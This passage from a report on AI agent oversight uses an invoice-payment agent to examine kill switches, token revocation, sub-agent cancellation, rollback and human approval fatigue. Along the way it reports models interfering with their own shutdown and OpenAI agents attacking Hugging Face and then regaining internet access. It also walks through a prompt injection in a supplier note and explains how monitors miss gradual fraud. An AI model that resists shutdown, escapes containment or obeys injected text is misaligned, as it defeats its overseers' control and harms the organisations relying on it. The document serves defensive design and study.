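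Logs can also be too long for people to read in full. The invoice agent makes 100,000 tool calls in an eight-hour day, and a person reading one log entry a second would need about 28 hours to get through them. Logs that include the model's reasoning and the documents it has read are much longer, and much of the text is repetitive. People therefore see mainly what software selects, and may never look at a harmful action that the software missed.

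Patient attackers can make harmful behaviour look normal. A fraudster who controls an approved supplier could raise its invoices by 2% a month, so that an invoice that began at €1,000 would be about €2,040 after three years. A monitor that compares each invoice with the previous few would raise no alarm, but one that compares it with the purchase order could, unless the fraudster has also had someone change the order.

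### The privacy cost

A monitor works better when it has more information, but it may then store more personal data than an audit log does, including whole emails from customers and everything an employee has typed to the agent. A manager could use these security records to judge how quickly a clerk works. The Australian Signals Directorate notes that agent systems attract attackers because they bring together prompts, company data and keys to other services. A full monitoring record gives those attackers a second target.

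Protecting users' privacy can also limit what developers learn. Anthropic's comparison of real sessions included only users who had agreed to let the company use their data. Users who refused may do different work and may handle more sensitive information.

A company can reduce the exposure by letting software examine the full record and showing people only the parts it flags. It can also delete the full record after a short time and keep only the flagged tasks and the basic audit log. If the company deletes the full record after 30 days and a supplier reports a missing payment on day 60, the audit log may still show who changed the bank details. But the email that led the agent to change them will be gone unless the monitor flagged the task at the time.

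## What does it take to stop an agent that is already acting?

When a monitor raises an alarm about the invoice agent, the company usually has to stop the payments before it knows what went wrong. People use the term "kill switch" for several different ways of stopping an agent, and each can leave something running.

| Type of stop | What happens | What may keep running |
|---|---|---|
| Revoking a credential | Services start refusing requests that use it | The agent's software, its other credentials, and payments that a service has already accepted |
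| Blocking a tool | The gateway refuses one kind of call | The agent's other tools, and any other route to the same service |
| Pausing a task | The agent stops between steps and keeps its place | Sub-agents and scheduled jobs |
| Ending a process | The operating system shuts down the agent's program | Work on other machines, and valid credentials that another program could use |
| Suspending a fleet | All the company's agents stop at once | Work that the agents have handed to other companies |
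| Withdrawing a model | The provider stops running the model | Queued payments, and agents that can switch to another model |

Most companies cannot withdraw a model themselves. A company using another firm's model can take its own agent offline but has no control over the model (Goryachev, *The AI Kill Switch Is Still a Human With 30 Minutes*, 2026). The model's developer does have that control. After its agents attacked Hugging Face in July, OpenAI quarantined the weights (the learned numbers that make up a model) of the model mainly responsible (OpenAI, *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead*, 2026).

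To stop the invoice agent, the company would probably block payments at the payments service first, because that is where the money leaves, and then revoke the agent's credentials. It would also pause the agent's program before ending it, so that investigators could examine what it held in memory.

### Who decides, and how the signal reaches the agent

A stop begins with a trigger, such as an alarm, an exceeded limit or a phone call from an unpaid supplier. A spending limit can work even when nobody has noticed the fault. *Four experiments in AI agent kill switches* (Hemingway, 2026) repeats a second-hand account of two agents that passed messages back and forth for eleven days while every health check looked normal. People noticed only when a bill for $47,000 arrived. If the cost built up evenly, a $1,000 cap would have stopped the agents within six hours.

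Someone then needs the authority to stop the agent. If only the head of accounts payable may stop the invoice agent, and she is on a two-hour flight, the agent can make another 500 payments before she lands. The company could let any clerk on duty stop the agent but require a manager to restart it, since a mistaken stop is usually easier to fix than a mistaken restart. OpenAI says it is writing clearer rules on who can stop a run and who can approve restarting it.

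The signal also has to work without the agent's cooperation, because tests have found that some models interfere with their own shutdown. In Hemingway's simplest experiment, the software around the agent checks a stop flag before every action. The flag should be stored where the agent cannot change it. But in the sample code, the agent keeps running if the flag is missing, so an outage that made the flag unreadable would disable the kill switch. The post recommends stopping the agent when it cannot read the flag, but then an outage would halt every agent that depends on the flag. A company might therefore use that setting for payments and let agents keep reading files during an outage.

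### Why a revoked token may still work

Suppose the operator revokes the invoice agent's access token at 10:00, an hour before it expires. The payments service may keep accepting the token until 11:00. Many access tokens are self-contained, so a service can check the signature and expiry time without contacting the authorisation server. This check is fast, but it doesn't detect revocation.

*OAuth 2.0 Token Revocation* (RFC 7009; Lodderstedt, Dronia and Scurtescu, 2013) defines how to ask an authorisation server to cancel a token. It does not specify how services learn that a token has been cancelled, but it describes two designs that help. In one, the token is a reference that the service checks with the authorisation server at every request. The service can then refuse the next request after a revocation, but the invoice agent's 100,000 daily tool calls could add 100,000 queries a day.

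The other design uses access tokens that expire quickly. The agent's software holds a refresh token, a longer-lived credential that it exchanges for each new access token. With five-minute access tokens, the software needs 96 in an eight-hour day, compared with eight if each lasted an hour. Once the operator revokes the refresh token, the agent can keep working for at most five minutes.

Revoking an access token may not stop an agent. RFC 7009 requires servers to support revoking refresh tokens but only recommends it for access tokens. A server that revokes an access token may leave the refresh token valid, and the agent's software can use it to get a replacement. The server also sends the same success response for a token it does not recognise, so an operator who submits the wrong token will see no error.

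The agent may have other ways to obtain a token. If it has a SPIFFE identity, SPIRE will keep renewing its certificate until someone deletes the agent's entry, and the agent's software can use the certificate to request new tokens. The OpenID Foundation white paper that South edited distinguishes revocation from de-provisioning, which permanently removes the agent's identity and all its permissions. A compromised agent that loses only its session may keep its registration and other systems' trust.

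A service can also learn of a revocation without asking about every token. In September 2025 the OpenID Foundation (2025) approved final versions of three standards for sharing security events. Under its Shared Signals Framework, the authorisation server can tell the payments service that a session has ended, and the service can then refuse a token that has not yet expired. The message format comes from the *OpenID Continuous Access Evaluation Profile 1.0*, which covers "human or robotic users". The two systems have to set up the connection beforehand, and the service still has to act on the message. The OpenID Foundation's *CAEP Interoperability Profile* (2026) sets out the minimum features that products need to exchange such messages, including one for revoked sessions.

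An operator may not know how many tokens an agent holds. *Global Token Revocation* (Parecki, 2026) proposes a single request that would make a server revoke all of a user's tokens and require the user to log in again. This could be too broad for an agent that works on an employee's behalf. If the tokens name Maria as their subject, as in the earlier example, revoking them would also log Maria out.

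### How much the agent can do before it stops

The number of payments that go through before a stop takes effect depends on how fast the agent works and on the total delay:

payments = payments per hour × (time to detect + time to decide + time to spread the stop)

The invoice agent makes about 250 payments an hour. If the company takes 30 minutes to detect a problem, 10 to decide and 5 to spread the stop to every service, the delay is 45 minutes:

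250 × 45 ÷ 60 ≈ 188 payments

If the payments service checks tokens offline and the credential stays valid for 60 minutes after the decision, the delay is 100 minutes:

250 × 100 ÷ 60 ≈ 417 payments

If payments average €1,000, the longer-lived credential lets through another €229,000 in the worst case, where the agent renewed its token just before the decision. A token halfway through its life would allow about 292 payments in total.

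| Situation | Detect | Decide | Spread | Payments before the stop |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original case | 30 min | 10 min | 5 min | 188 |
| Credential stays valid for an hour | 30 min | 10 min | 60 min | 417 |
| The stop spreads instantly | 30 min | 10 min | 0 min | 167 |
| Software decides instead of a person | 30 min | 0 min | 5 min | 146 |
| The monitor detects the problem sooner | 5 min | 10 min | 5 min | 83 |

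A company with hour-long tokens should therefore shorten them first. After that, faster detection would help most. *Law at the Speed of AI* (2026) cites NVIDIA's claim that its Sentry hardware design can quarantine an agent within milliseconds of an attempt to leave its boundary. In the original case, a stop that fast would prevent only 21 of the 188 payments, because the other 167 would go through before people had detected the problem and decided what to do.

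The loss again depends on the cause. A fault that misdirects one payment in a hundred would affect about two of the 188, while a fraudster could redirect them all and might also make larger and more frequent payments. The cap of €350,000 an hour from the earlier example would limit the loss to €262,500 over 45 minutes, or about €583,000 over 100 minutes.

### Stopping sub-agents without stopping everyone else's work

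An agent's sub-agents may continue after the agent stops. Agents often share sub-agents, and *VERA* (2026), a proposal for revocation among agents that work across organisations, shows that revoking everything below the stopped agent in the delegation chain can stop too much or too little.

Suppose the company runs an invoice agent and a support agent, and both use the same lookup agent to find supplier records. The invoice agent has also started a sub-agent to check account numbers. If the company revokes every agent below the invoice agent, the support agent loses the lookup agent too. If the sub-agent runs on another company's systems, a revocation that covers only the first company's systems may miss it.

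*VERA* calculates which agents should lose their authority from a graph of who has delegated to whom:

agents to stop = reach(G) \ reach(G \ {e})

Here G is the full set of delegations and e is the one the company withdraws. The function reach gives every agent with an unbroken chain of authority, and the backslash means "except for". In the example, the company withdraws its delegation to the invoice agent:

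| | Invoice agent | Account checker | Support agent | Lookup agent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Has authority before the withdrawal | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Has authority after it | No | No | Yes | Yes |
| Should stop | Yes | Yes | No | No |

This gives the right list only if the company has recorded every delegation, and *VERA* does not cover how to notify each agent's services.

The lookup agent may also still have a job from the invoice agent in its queue. Zhu and Wang (2026), in *Authorization Revocation for Long-Running AI Agents*, argue that a shared agent may continue only if its remaining work has valid authority from another source. The lookup agent can finish the support agent's requests, but it should not use the support agent's authority to finish the invoice agent's job.

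*Law at the Speed of AI* proposes writing revocation into contracts as a legal kill switch, so that withdrawing an agent's authority also invalidates every credential derived from it, including those of its sub-agents. The paper's reason is that revocation does not depend wholly on the agent's cooperation. But it does depend on the services that receive the credentials, and a service that checks tokens offline may accept one whose legal authority has ended.

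### Actions already under way

Even if every agent stops and every token becomes invalid, a payment can still go through because a service accepted it earlier. Zhu and Wang describe a case in which an operator receives confirmation that a task has been cancelled, revokes its token and sees its program exit. All three signs of success are accurate, but a message from the task is already waiting in another system's queue, and that system later carries it out.

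Cancellation in the Model Context Protocol and in A2A, a protocol for communication between agents, is a request to stop. A service may already have gone too far to comply. What the company can do about one of the invoice agent's payments depends on where it is:

| Where the payment is | What the company can do |
|---|---|
| The model has proposed it | Discard it at the gateway |
| It is in the payments service's queue | Remove it from the queue |
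| The bank has accepted it for later | Ask the bank to cancel it |
| The money has reached the other account | Ask for it back |

To prevent late effects, Zhu and Wang combine two steps. First, the authorisation server stops issuing anything under the old authority. Then each service that can cause an effect sets up a fence, a point after which it refuses any action that depends on that authority, even one already in its queue. The company also has to account for everything the service accepted before the fence.

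In the tests, three runs that used only cancellation or only the first step let a scheduled action go through, while two runs that also used fences blocked it. These were small software tests without real outside services, so they show how the method works but not whether banks or cloud providers would support it.

The method reports one of three results: the old authority can have no further effects, it still can, or nobody can tell. If a service reveals nothing about its queue, the result is the third, however long the operator waits. Many stop buttons have no way to report that third result, and an operator may assume that a service has stopped because it sends no response.

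Stopping an agent can also trigger another task. *Safe AI Evaluation* (2026), a paper on testing agents, gives the example of a program that begins a task when it no longer receives a regular signal from the agent. Operators have to disable that task before they stop the agent, so they need a record of the work each agent has started, delegated or scheduled.

### Undoing the damage and restarting

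Once the agent has stopped, the company can try to reverse what it did. The audit log lists the records the agent changed, but correcting them may not be enough. If the invoice agent saved a note that supplier 881 has a new bank account, it may use the fraudulent account again even after a clerk corrects the supplier record. *Safety in Self-Evolving Agents* (2026) argues that a rollback should cover the agent's memory, summaries, permissions, stored plans and any files it has shared with other agents. It also recommends isolating this material and recording where it came from before deleting any of it, so that the repair does not destroy evidence.

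Public accounts of agent systems rarely explain in detail how to undo an agent's actions. *When Agents Act Unwatched* (2026) reviewed 63 public artifacts, including research papers, and found that only two clearly provided for recovery or rollback. Another 38 did so partly, often without specifying which effects were reversible. The systems may have controls that the documents do not mention.

Restarting too early can bring the problem back. On 5 July 2026, OpenAI's security team responded to misuse of an internal software service by blocking a known attack route and removing exposed credentials. The team later rebuilt the service, and OpenAI resumed its evaluations before the people leading the response knew how much the agents had been communicating through the service. By 8 July, agents had found another way to reach the internet.

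The company should therefore restart the invoice agent only after finding the cause and testing a repair, for example by giving a copy of the agent the email that misled it. The company can then issue new credentials and start with a low limit, such as 25 payments an hour. If the repair has failed, the agent could make about 19 payments during a 45-minute delay, instead of 188.

### The Berkeley Profile and its critics

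The Agentic AI Risk-Management Standards Profile, which the University of California, Berkeley's Center for Long-Term Cybersecurity published in February 2026, gives advice on many of these steps. It extends NIST's AI Risk Management Framework to agents. PPC Land's *UC Berkeley unveils framework as AI agents threaten to outrun oversight* (2026) summarises its shutdown recommendations:

- Monitoring systems should trigger an emergency shutdown automatically when an agent goes outside its authorised scope or crosses a risk threshold.
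- The organisation should decide in advance, by severity, whether to shut down all or part of the system. A partial shutdown can remove particular capabilities or permissions.
- People should have a manual method as a last resort.
- Safeguards should prevent agents from getting round a shutdown.
- The organisation should investigate the cause and identify repairs before it reactivates the agent.

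In March, CodeX, Stanford Law School's centre for legal technology, published *Kill Switches Don't Work If the Agent Writes the Policy*. The article calls the Profile the most comprehensive public framework of its kind, but objects that the Profile's shutdown advice treats a system of agents as one entity. An agent may have delegated tasks, distributed API keys and started parallel work before anyone stops it. The article warns that shutting down the parent agent does not stop the agents it started.

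The criticism is fair as far as shutdown is concerned. The recommendations PPC Land summarises don't cover finding sub-agents or cancelling work an agent has handed on. An organisation could follow them all and still have an account checker running on another company's systems.

The Profile does address systems of agents more generally. According to PPC Land, it advises testing agents together, dividing tasks so that one compromised agent can do less damage, and keeping agents' traffic separate from other traffic. These measures limit how far a problem spreads before a shutdown. Removing an agent's permissions, another option in the Profile, could also restrict its sub-agents if their permissions depend on the parent's.

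The CodeX author promotes his own catalogue of 48 controls as the remedy. It includes a kill switch that saves the agent's state, a way to reverse changes and isolate the agent, and limits on spending. His control for systems of agents stops compromised instructions from spreading between them, but it would not cancel a task that a sub-agent has already legitimately accepted.

The Profile's gap partly reflects the state of the research. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) describes a companion report that lists interruptibility among ten principles for managing agents. It adds that some of the principles are well established, while those involving multi-agent systems are still being researched.

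### The cost of a wrongful or badly timed stop

Stopping an agent can also cause harm. A one-hour stop delays 250 invoices, and some suppliers may charge late fees. *Safe AI Evaluation* recommends that a trusted replacement take over before the agent stops if the service has to keep running. For example, if an agent controls the cooling in a food warehouse, switching the agent off without a replacement could spoil the stock.

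The timing of the stop also matters. Suppose the invoice agent is stopped after submitting a payment but before recording it in the ledger. When the agent restarts, the ledger still shows the invoice as unpaid, so the agent pays it again. The company can prevent this by giving each invoice a unique payment reference and having the payments service reject any reference it has already processed.

The company can decide whether to stop the agent before checking an alarm by comparing the expected loss from letting it run with the cost of stopping it. Suppose checking takes 30 minutes, in which the agent makes 125 payments worth €125,000 in total, and a 30-minute halt costs €500 in late fees and staff time. If the suspected problem is a fraudster who has taken over every payment, stopping first is worthwhile if the chance that the alarm is real exceeds 0.4% (€500 ÷ €125,000). If the suspected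 problem is a fault that misdirects one payment in a hundred, only €1,250 is at risk, and the chance would have to exceed 40%.

Even rare false alarms can waste much of an agent's working time if each one stops all its work. The most accurate monitor in the earlier example raised 10 false alarms a day. If each one stopped the agent for 30 minutes, the agent would lose five hours of its eight-hour day. A company can avoid most of this lost time by holding only the suspicious payment and stopping the agent completely only when an alarm suggests a takeover.

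An attacker could also stop an agent. A competitor who knew what set off the alarm might send invoices designed to trigger it at the end of the month. The system that issues stops therefore needs its own access controls and log. RFC 7009 requires a client to identify itself before revoking a token, and lets it revoke only tokens issued to it.

### Automated shutdown and the need for drills

OpenAI told the Democratic representatives Greg Casar and Doris Matsui in a letter that engineers were developing "automated shutdown capabilities", software to stop some agents without waiting for a person (Reuters, *OpenAI Building 'Automated Shutdown' Capabilities For AI Tools, Letter To Lawmakers Says*, 2026). The letter became public at the start of September, while Congress was considering an AI Kill Switch Act that would let officials order such shutdowns. Casar (2026), who dates the letter to 31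 August, called the response insufficient because OpenAI had not released the logs of the July attack.

The letter added little to OpenAI's existing plans, which The Next Web's *OpenAI tells House Democrats it is building automated shutdown capability* (2026) notes were already public. In its August post, the company said its end goal was fully autonomous shutdown for severe issues, with milder responses for lesser ones, but it gave no date. For now, people decide whether to shut an agent down, under the 30-minute rule for severe alerts described earlier.

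Goryachev points out that those 30 minutes are for checking the alert and do not include stopping the agent. OpenAI has not published the full time from an alert to a stopped agent. Goryachev advises companies to measure their own response time, from alert to stopped agent, in a real test and to record the date of their latest test.

The invoice company could run such a drill on a copy of its system with dummy payments. The test agent should have a newly renewed hour-long token, a payment waiting in a queue and a sub-agent at work. Someone would then raise an alarm on a Saturday night without warning the staff on call. The company should record when the payments service accepts the last payment, which may be well after the control panel shows the agent as stopped.

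## When should a person decide, and when does approval become a formality?

A company that can stop its invoice agent quickly still has to decide which payments should wait for a person's approval. People who face a constant stream of requests tend to approve them without much thought, so the company has to be selective about what it asks a clerk to judge, even though asking about every payment looks safest.

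### Four roles for people

People can oversee an agent in four ways:

| Role | Example at the invoice company | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Writing the rules | The head of accounts payable decides that the agent may never change bank details | Nobody can foresee every case |
| Approving single actions | A clerk permits a payment to a new supplier before it goes out | It takes time, and attention fades |
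| Supervising | An operator watches the agent work and can interrupt it | An action may finish before the operator reacts |
| Reviewing afterwards | An accountant checks a sample of yesterday's payments | The money may be gone |

People move between these roles as they gain experience. The companion report to *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* cites measurements by Anthropic in which experienced users let more actions through automatically but also interrupted their agents more often.

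An approval is useful only if the action waits for it. The Berkeley Profile recommends human checkpoints triggered by thresholds such as the number of calls an agent has made. The Stanford Law School article objects that the agent may have made the important decisions by then. If the invoice agent paused for a person after every 1,000 tool calls, it would pay about 20 invoices, worth €20,000, before each pause. The article also doubts that an agent's work divides into steps where a checkpoint would fit. This objection is weaker against checkpoints on particular actions, because a gateway can hold a single payment call however long the plan behind it.

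### Why the rules matter most

Judgment about what is acceptable matters most when people write the rules. Software can compare 2,000 payments a day with a €5,000 limit, but someone has to decide that €5,000 is the right limit and answer for that choice. The statement of authority that Popovski wants boards to approve would record such choices. A mistake in a rule can also affect many more payments than a clerk's mistake in approving one.

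Software also works better when a person has told it what is forbidden. In *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow*, Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues (2026) tested a monitor that traces where an agent's data came from and compares each proposed action with the user's restrictions. It detected 69 of 80 cases in which individually permitted steps added up to something forbidden. Without the user's restrictions, it detected only 30, and its false alerts rose from 5 to 15 in 120 harmless cases.

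However, rules help only if they settle whether an action is allowed. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, Yan (2026) had 113 people without software backgrounds supervise a simulated assistant. It attempted 18 actions, seven of which went beyond its task, such as reading private messages. One group approved or refused each action. Another decided only on the actions that a model referred to them. The rest set a rule in advance (allow, ask or never) for each of four kinds of action.

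The people who wrote rules blocked about 40% of the excessive actions, compared with 60% in the group that decided everything and 54% in the group helped by a model. They blocked fewer mainly because 114 of their 140 rules were "ask" rules, which postponed the decision. When asked, they approved two-thirds of the excessive actions. The "never" rules blocked every action they covered.

The rule writers saw requests only for actions they had marked "ask", so their approval rate can't be compared directly with the other groups'. Yan counted an action as excessive if the task didn't call for it, even if the participant might have welcomed it. For example, all 31 rule writers who were asked about a call to the airport to confirm a flight approved it.

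### Choosing which actions need approval

Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority recommends human approval for high-stakes decisions, irreversible actions, unusual behaviour and anything the user has marked as off limits, according to the Singapore Consensus companion report. The gym case suggests also considering people outside the organisation and whether the instruction was clear. For the invoice company, the questions might be:

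| Question | More reason to ask a person | Less reason to ask |
|---|---|---|
| Can someone undo it? | An instant bank transfer | A payment scheduled for tomorrow |
| How much harm could it do? | A €50,000 payment | A €50 payment |
| Is it new? | The first payment to a supplier | The fortieth monthly payment of the same amount |
| Does it affect outsiders? | Cancelling a supplier's order | Correcting a typing error in the ledger |
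| Is the instruction clear? | "Sort out this supplier" | "Pay invoice 4417" |

The company can apply them in this order:

1. Forbid actions that nobody should approve during routine work, such as changing bank details. Anthropic has a similar category in Claude Code's auto mode for sending code or secrets to outsiders. A user who wants to do that has to leave the mode or run the command personally.
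2. Let the agent take small, reversible actions without asking, such as drafting a ledger entry.
3. Require approval for actions that are hard to undo and could do serious harm, to the company or to anyone else.
4. Lower the threshold when something is new. The company might require approval above €5,000 for a familiar supplier and for any amount with a new one.
5. If the instruction is unclear, have the agent ask what the person meant before it proposes an action.
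6. Count the resulting requests and compare them with the time people have.

If there are too many approval requests, the company can narrow the agent's permissions or make more actions reversible. For example, it could hold payments to new suppliers until the next morning so that a clerk can check them together and cancel any that look wrong.

A rough calculation can help with borderline cases:

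value of a review = chance the action is wrong × loss if it is × chance the reviewer notices

Suppose a three-minute review costs €2 of a clerk's time, and the clerk notices 60% of bad payments. If 0.1% of routine €1,000 payments are wrong, reviewing one saves €0.60 on average, less than the review costs. If 2% of first payments of the same size to new suppliers are wrong, reviewing one saves €12. But if the clerk is tired and notices only 10% of bad payments, that saving falls to €2, the same as the cost. The company should also count harm to suppliers and other outsiders as part of the loss from a bad payment, or it will review too little.

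### How many approvals people can handle

If a clerk needs three minutes to check each of the day's 2,000 invoices, approving them all takes:

2,000 × 3 minutes = 6,000 minutes = 100 hours a day

That is the full-time work of more than 12 clerks. If the company requires approval only for new payees and large sums, and these make up 5% of invoices, the work takes:

100 × 3 minutes = 300 minutes = 5 hours a day

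One clerk can do this, but the margin is small:

| What people approve | Requests a day | Time for each | Total time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Every tool call | 100,000 | 15 seconds | 417 hours |
| Every invoice | 2,000 | 3 minutes | 100 hours |
| New payees and large sums | 100 | 3 minutes | 5 hours |
| New payees and large sums, with a phone call to the supplier | 100 | 10 minutes | 17 hours |

The number of clerks needed also depends on when requests arrive. If half of the 100 requests arrive in the last hour before the bank's 6 p.m. deadline, the company needs three clerks for that hour. Otherwise some payments will have to wait until the next day. They should not go through just because nobody answered the request.

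The volume can also grow faster than the staff. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) examined a software company whose chief technology officer asked engineers in June 2025 to use AI to double their output, measured by merged pull requests. Pull requests are proposed code changes that colleagues normally review before they take effect. The study covered 196,212 merged pull requests from January 2024 to April 2026.

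The number of pull requests grew to 3.1 times its early-2025 level, but the number of reviewers to only 1.5 times, so each reviewer's load doubled. The share of pull requests that a person reviewed fell from 89% to 68%, while the share that AI reviewed rose from about 19% to 84%. The share of pull requests with a written comment from a human reviewer fell from about 39% to 21%. The typical reviewer still commented on about three pull requests a month, but approved about twice as many without comment as before.

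If the invoice company's approvals and staff grew at those rates, its clerks would have 87 seconds for each request instead of three minutes.

The software company accepted about the same share of changes as before, and the share that reversed earlier changes fell slightly. But these measures of quality can miss hidden defects and code that will be hard to maintain. He and colleagues advise companies to plan review capacity along with output and to decide in advance which changes may go through without human review.

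Whether a person reviews a code change may depend more on how many changes the contributor submits than on whether AI wrote the code. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) examined public software projects for AI research. People reviewed about 80% of changes with no detected AI use. The rate was typically about eight percentage points lower for changes with detected AI use, but this gap disappeared when the results were weighted by contributor rather than by volume of changes. Among accounts that submitted very large numbers of changes, the review rate fell from about 50% in early 2024 to below 30%, whether or not they used AI.

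### Consent fatigue and automation bias

Consent fatigue is the habit of approving requests after barely reading them, because there are so many. Automation bias is excessive trust in a machine's output, so a reviewer may read a request carefully and still believe the agent too readily.

An agent that asks for approval too often can train its user to click "allow" just to keep work from stalling. In its August 2026 post, NIST compares this consent fatigue with an attack on login systems, in which the attacker sends a victim one login prompt after another until the victim approves one to make them stop. If Maria approves a payment just to keep the work moving, the audit log will record her approval but not whether she considered the payment. NIST adds that such approvals no longer provide the accountability they were meant to.

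Claude Code users accepted 93% of permission prompts according to Anthropic's earlier post on auto mode, and 97% according to its August 2026 post. A careful reviewer would also approve 97% of requests if 97% were safe, so a high rate does not prove carelessness. But users rejected 39% of the plans Claude Code presented for approval, which suggests they think harder about a whole plan than about a single command, though some may have rejected a plan only because they preferred a different approach.

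Anthropic's test with planted commands is stronger evidence. Paid testers blocked about 17% of the dangerous commands that appeared early in a session, but only about 5% of those that appeared after 50 or more prompts. The testers were not working on their own projects, so they had less to lose than ordinary users. Anthropic also had an interest in the result, because it was arguing for replacing the prompts with its own monitor.

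Many users avoid permission prompts. By June 2026, 49.5% of active users of Claude Code's command-line version had created a standing permission for shell commands, the typed instructions that control a computer. A quarter of interactive sessions started in a mode that bypassed the prompts.

More careful reading would not solve automation bias. In *Looks Fine to Me* (2026), 36 people did programming tasks with an agent that sometimes produced correct work, sometimes failed visibly and sometimes left a hidden defect. People who missed a hidden defect were often highly confident. Some ran general checks that could not have revealed the defect, and others found evidence of it but misread that evidence.

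Oversight can still help. In *Dark Patterns Meet GUI Agents* (2025), each participant did eight web tasks alone and eight while overseeing OpenAI's web agent, Operator. Some of the websites had designs meant to manipulate users. According to Hossain and colleagues' summary of the results, overseeing the agent helped people avoid these designs but also narrowed their attention and added to their mental load.

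One response to consent fatigue is to ask for approval less often and have each request cover a larger decision. NIST mentions approved "flight plans", in which a person agrees to a set of actions in advance. For example, a clerk could approve a list of 40 payments in the morning, and the payments service would reject anything not on the list.

### What a reviewer must see and be able to do

A request can look harmless when the reason to refuse it lies in earlier steps. Hossain and colleagues give the example of a user who tells an agent to send only summary totals to an outside auditor. An instruction hidden in a supplier's note leads the agent to copy the full invoice data into a file called `report.csv`. The agent then asks to send `report.csv` to the auditor. The recipient is approved and the file name is ordinary, so a reviewer who sees only this request has no reason to refuse it.

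They tested four ways of presenting such requests on 80 volunteers. Each person saw one version and decided on 12 requests, half of them unsafe.

| What the reviewer saw | Unsafe requests approved | Safe requests approved | Median time |
|---|---|---|---|
| A short description of the action | 55.0% | 91.7% | 16.3 seconds |
| The exact details of the action | 43.3% | 90.0% | 23.4 seconds |
| The details, the user's original instructions and a full log | 32.5% | 87.5% | 38.6 seconds |
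| The same information, organised around the action's consequences | 24.2% | 85.8% | 33.2 seconds |

Most of the improvement came from giving reviewers more information. Organising it may have helped further, but the study was too small to be sure. When a violation depended on a chain of several steps, reviewers did equally badly with the log and the organised version, approving 7 of 30 unsafe requests in each case.

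The organised version quotes the user's original restriction and takes the exact details of the action from a trusted record, not from the agent's description. It then states what the action would do in combination with earlier steps, and links that statement to the evidence. If evidence is missing, it says so. For the invoice agent, a request might read:

> Pay €4,000 to supplier 881. The agent has already paid this supplier €8,000 today. Company rule: a manager must approve any total above €5,000. No purchase order was found for this invoice.

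A person approving all 2,000 invoices in an eight-hour day would have 14.4 seconds for each. The volunteers took longer than that over the short descriptions and still approved more than half of the unsafe requests.

Half of the requests these volunteers reviewed were unsafe. Real reviewers may do worse, because they probably see unsafe requests less often. In Anthropic's test, where dangerous commands were rare, people caught fewer than 14% of them. The tasks differed, but the invoice clerks' work is closer to Anthropic's test in this respect. The company could measure how well its clerks catch fraud by occasionally adding a fake invoice to the queue, with the payment disabled.

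The reviewer also needs more choices than yes and no. The Singapore Consensus companion report describes LangChain software that lets a person approve, edit or reject a tool call, and an Amazon service that lets the person change an action's details before it goes ahead. A clerk should also be able to ask for more evidence, pause the agent and pass a difficult case to a manager. If the agent changes the account number after the clerk has approved the payment, it has to ask for approval again.

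The clerk must also be free to refuse. If managers judge clerks by how many payments they clear, or complain whenever a supplier is paid late, clerks will learn to approve. The EU's AI Act treats the power to override a system as part of human oversight.

### When the rules run out

Kaptein and colleagues, whose formal model takes an agent's earlier steps into account, argue that human approval is an action a governance system can invoke, much as it might block a payment, and not a governance system in itself. The system still needs a policy for when to ask, what to show the reviewer and what the agent may do after an approval.

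Without such a policy, they argue, approval has three weaknesses. A large group of agents can produce more requests than people can review. An agent may have broken a rule before it asks for approval. An attacker can lead an agent to the approval gate through a series of steps that each look innocent, as in the auditor example. The evidence on review volume and on short prompts supports their argument.

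People may still be needed even if the rules improve. Kaptein and colleagues accept that a person who sees the full context can exercise judgement that no policy function can replicate. Suppose a flood closes a long-standing supplier's factory and its bank branch, and the supplier asks for early payment into a different account. The company's rule is to refuse such requests, which is nearly always right because so many are fraudulent. But a clerk who knows the supplier can phone the owner, confirm the story and weigh the remaining risk of fraud against the risk that the supplier will go out of business. The company could add an exception for floods, but the next case might involve a strike or a failed bank.

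Software can help find these cases. Hossain and colleagues' monitor returns one of three results: allowed, violation or unknown. The version they tested blocked unknown cases as well as violations, and the agent completed only 76.7% of its legitimate tasks when some records were missing. They suggest sending unknown cases to a person, with a note of the missing evidence. People would then spend their time on the cases the software cannot decide.

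Their decisions can also improve the rules. If clerks keep refusing one kind of payment, the company can forbid it, and if they keep approving another, the company might stop requiring approval for it. The Singapore Consensus companion report calls this graduated autonomy, because the agent gains freedom as it proves reliable.

Showing that an agent is reliable can take thousands of correct payments. If an agent makes n payments without an error, its true error rate could still plausibly be as high as about 3 ÷ n. After 300 correct payments, the rate could still be about 1%, or 20 wrong payments a day. The company would need about 6,000 correct payments to be reasonably confident of no more than one error a day. This assumes that the payments resemble future ones and that the clerks would have noticed any errors. A new version of the model may behave differently, so the company should restart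 the count when the model changes.

### Approval by a second model

A second model can also reduce the number of requests by approving routine actions, as Anthropic's monitor does in Claude Code. In the test with planted commands, the monitor blocked 800 commands that the testers approved, while the testers blocked only 6 that the monitor allowed. The monitor is a large improvement over reviewers who have stopped paying attention.

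Anthropic accepts that it may be a step backwards for someone who checks every action carefully, and still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to important systems themselves.

A good model also can't make up for a careless reviewer. In Yan's study, the model allowed eight of the 18 actions and referred the other ten to the participant. The ten included all seven that went beyond the task. The participants then approved 46% of them.

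Some checks need neither a second language model nor a person. Hossain and colleagues also used their monitor to block actions automatically, based on the record of where data came from. In 120 runs containing attacks, the number in which one agent carried out an unsafe action fell from 52 to 6. The agent completed 100 of 120 harmless runs, down from 104. These were scripted tests with nearly complete records, which many companies don't have.

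People remain responsible for what the second model may approve. In Claude Code, they can specify which services it trusts, which kinds of action it blocks and which exceptions it makes. A company that keeps the default settings is relying on Anthropic's judgement, and someone there should know what the settings are. The head of accounts payable who lets a model approve payments below €5,000 has to answer for that decision, because the company can't hold the model to account.

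Someone also has to be available when the model refers a case. If Claude Code is running unattended and the monitor keeps blocking its actions, the program shuts down because nobody is available to decide. An invoice agent in the same position should leave the payment unpaid and notify a clerk the next morning.

Finally, people have to check the approvals that the model gives. Suppose clerks approve 100 of the 2,000 daily invoices and the model approves the other 1,900. Reviewing a random 1% of those afterwards means checking 19 invoices, which takes just under an hour. If 1% of the model's approvals are wrong, the chance of finding at least one in a day's sample is only about 17%:

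1 − 0.99¹⁹ ≈ 0.17

Over ten working days, the chance rises to about 85%. By then the model will have approved about 190 wrong payments, so a clerk who finds one should look for others with the same cause before correcting it.

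## Which layers failed in the agent incidents of 2026?

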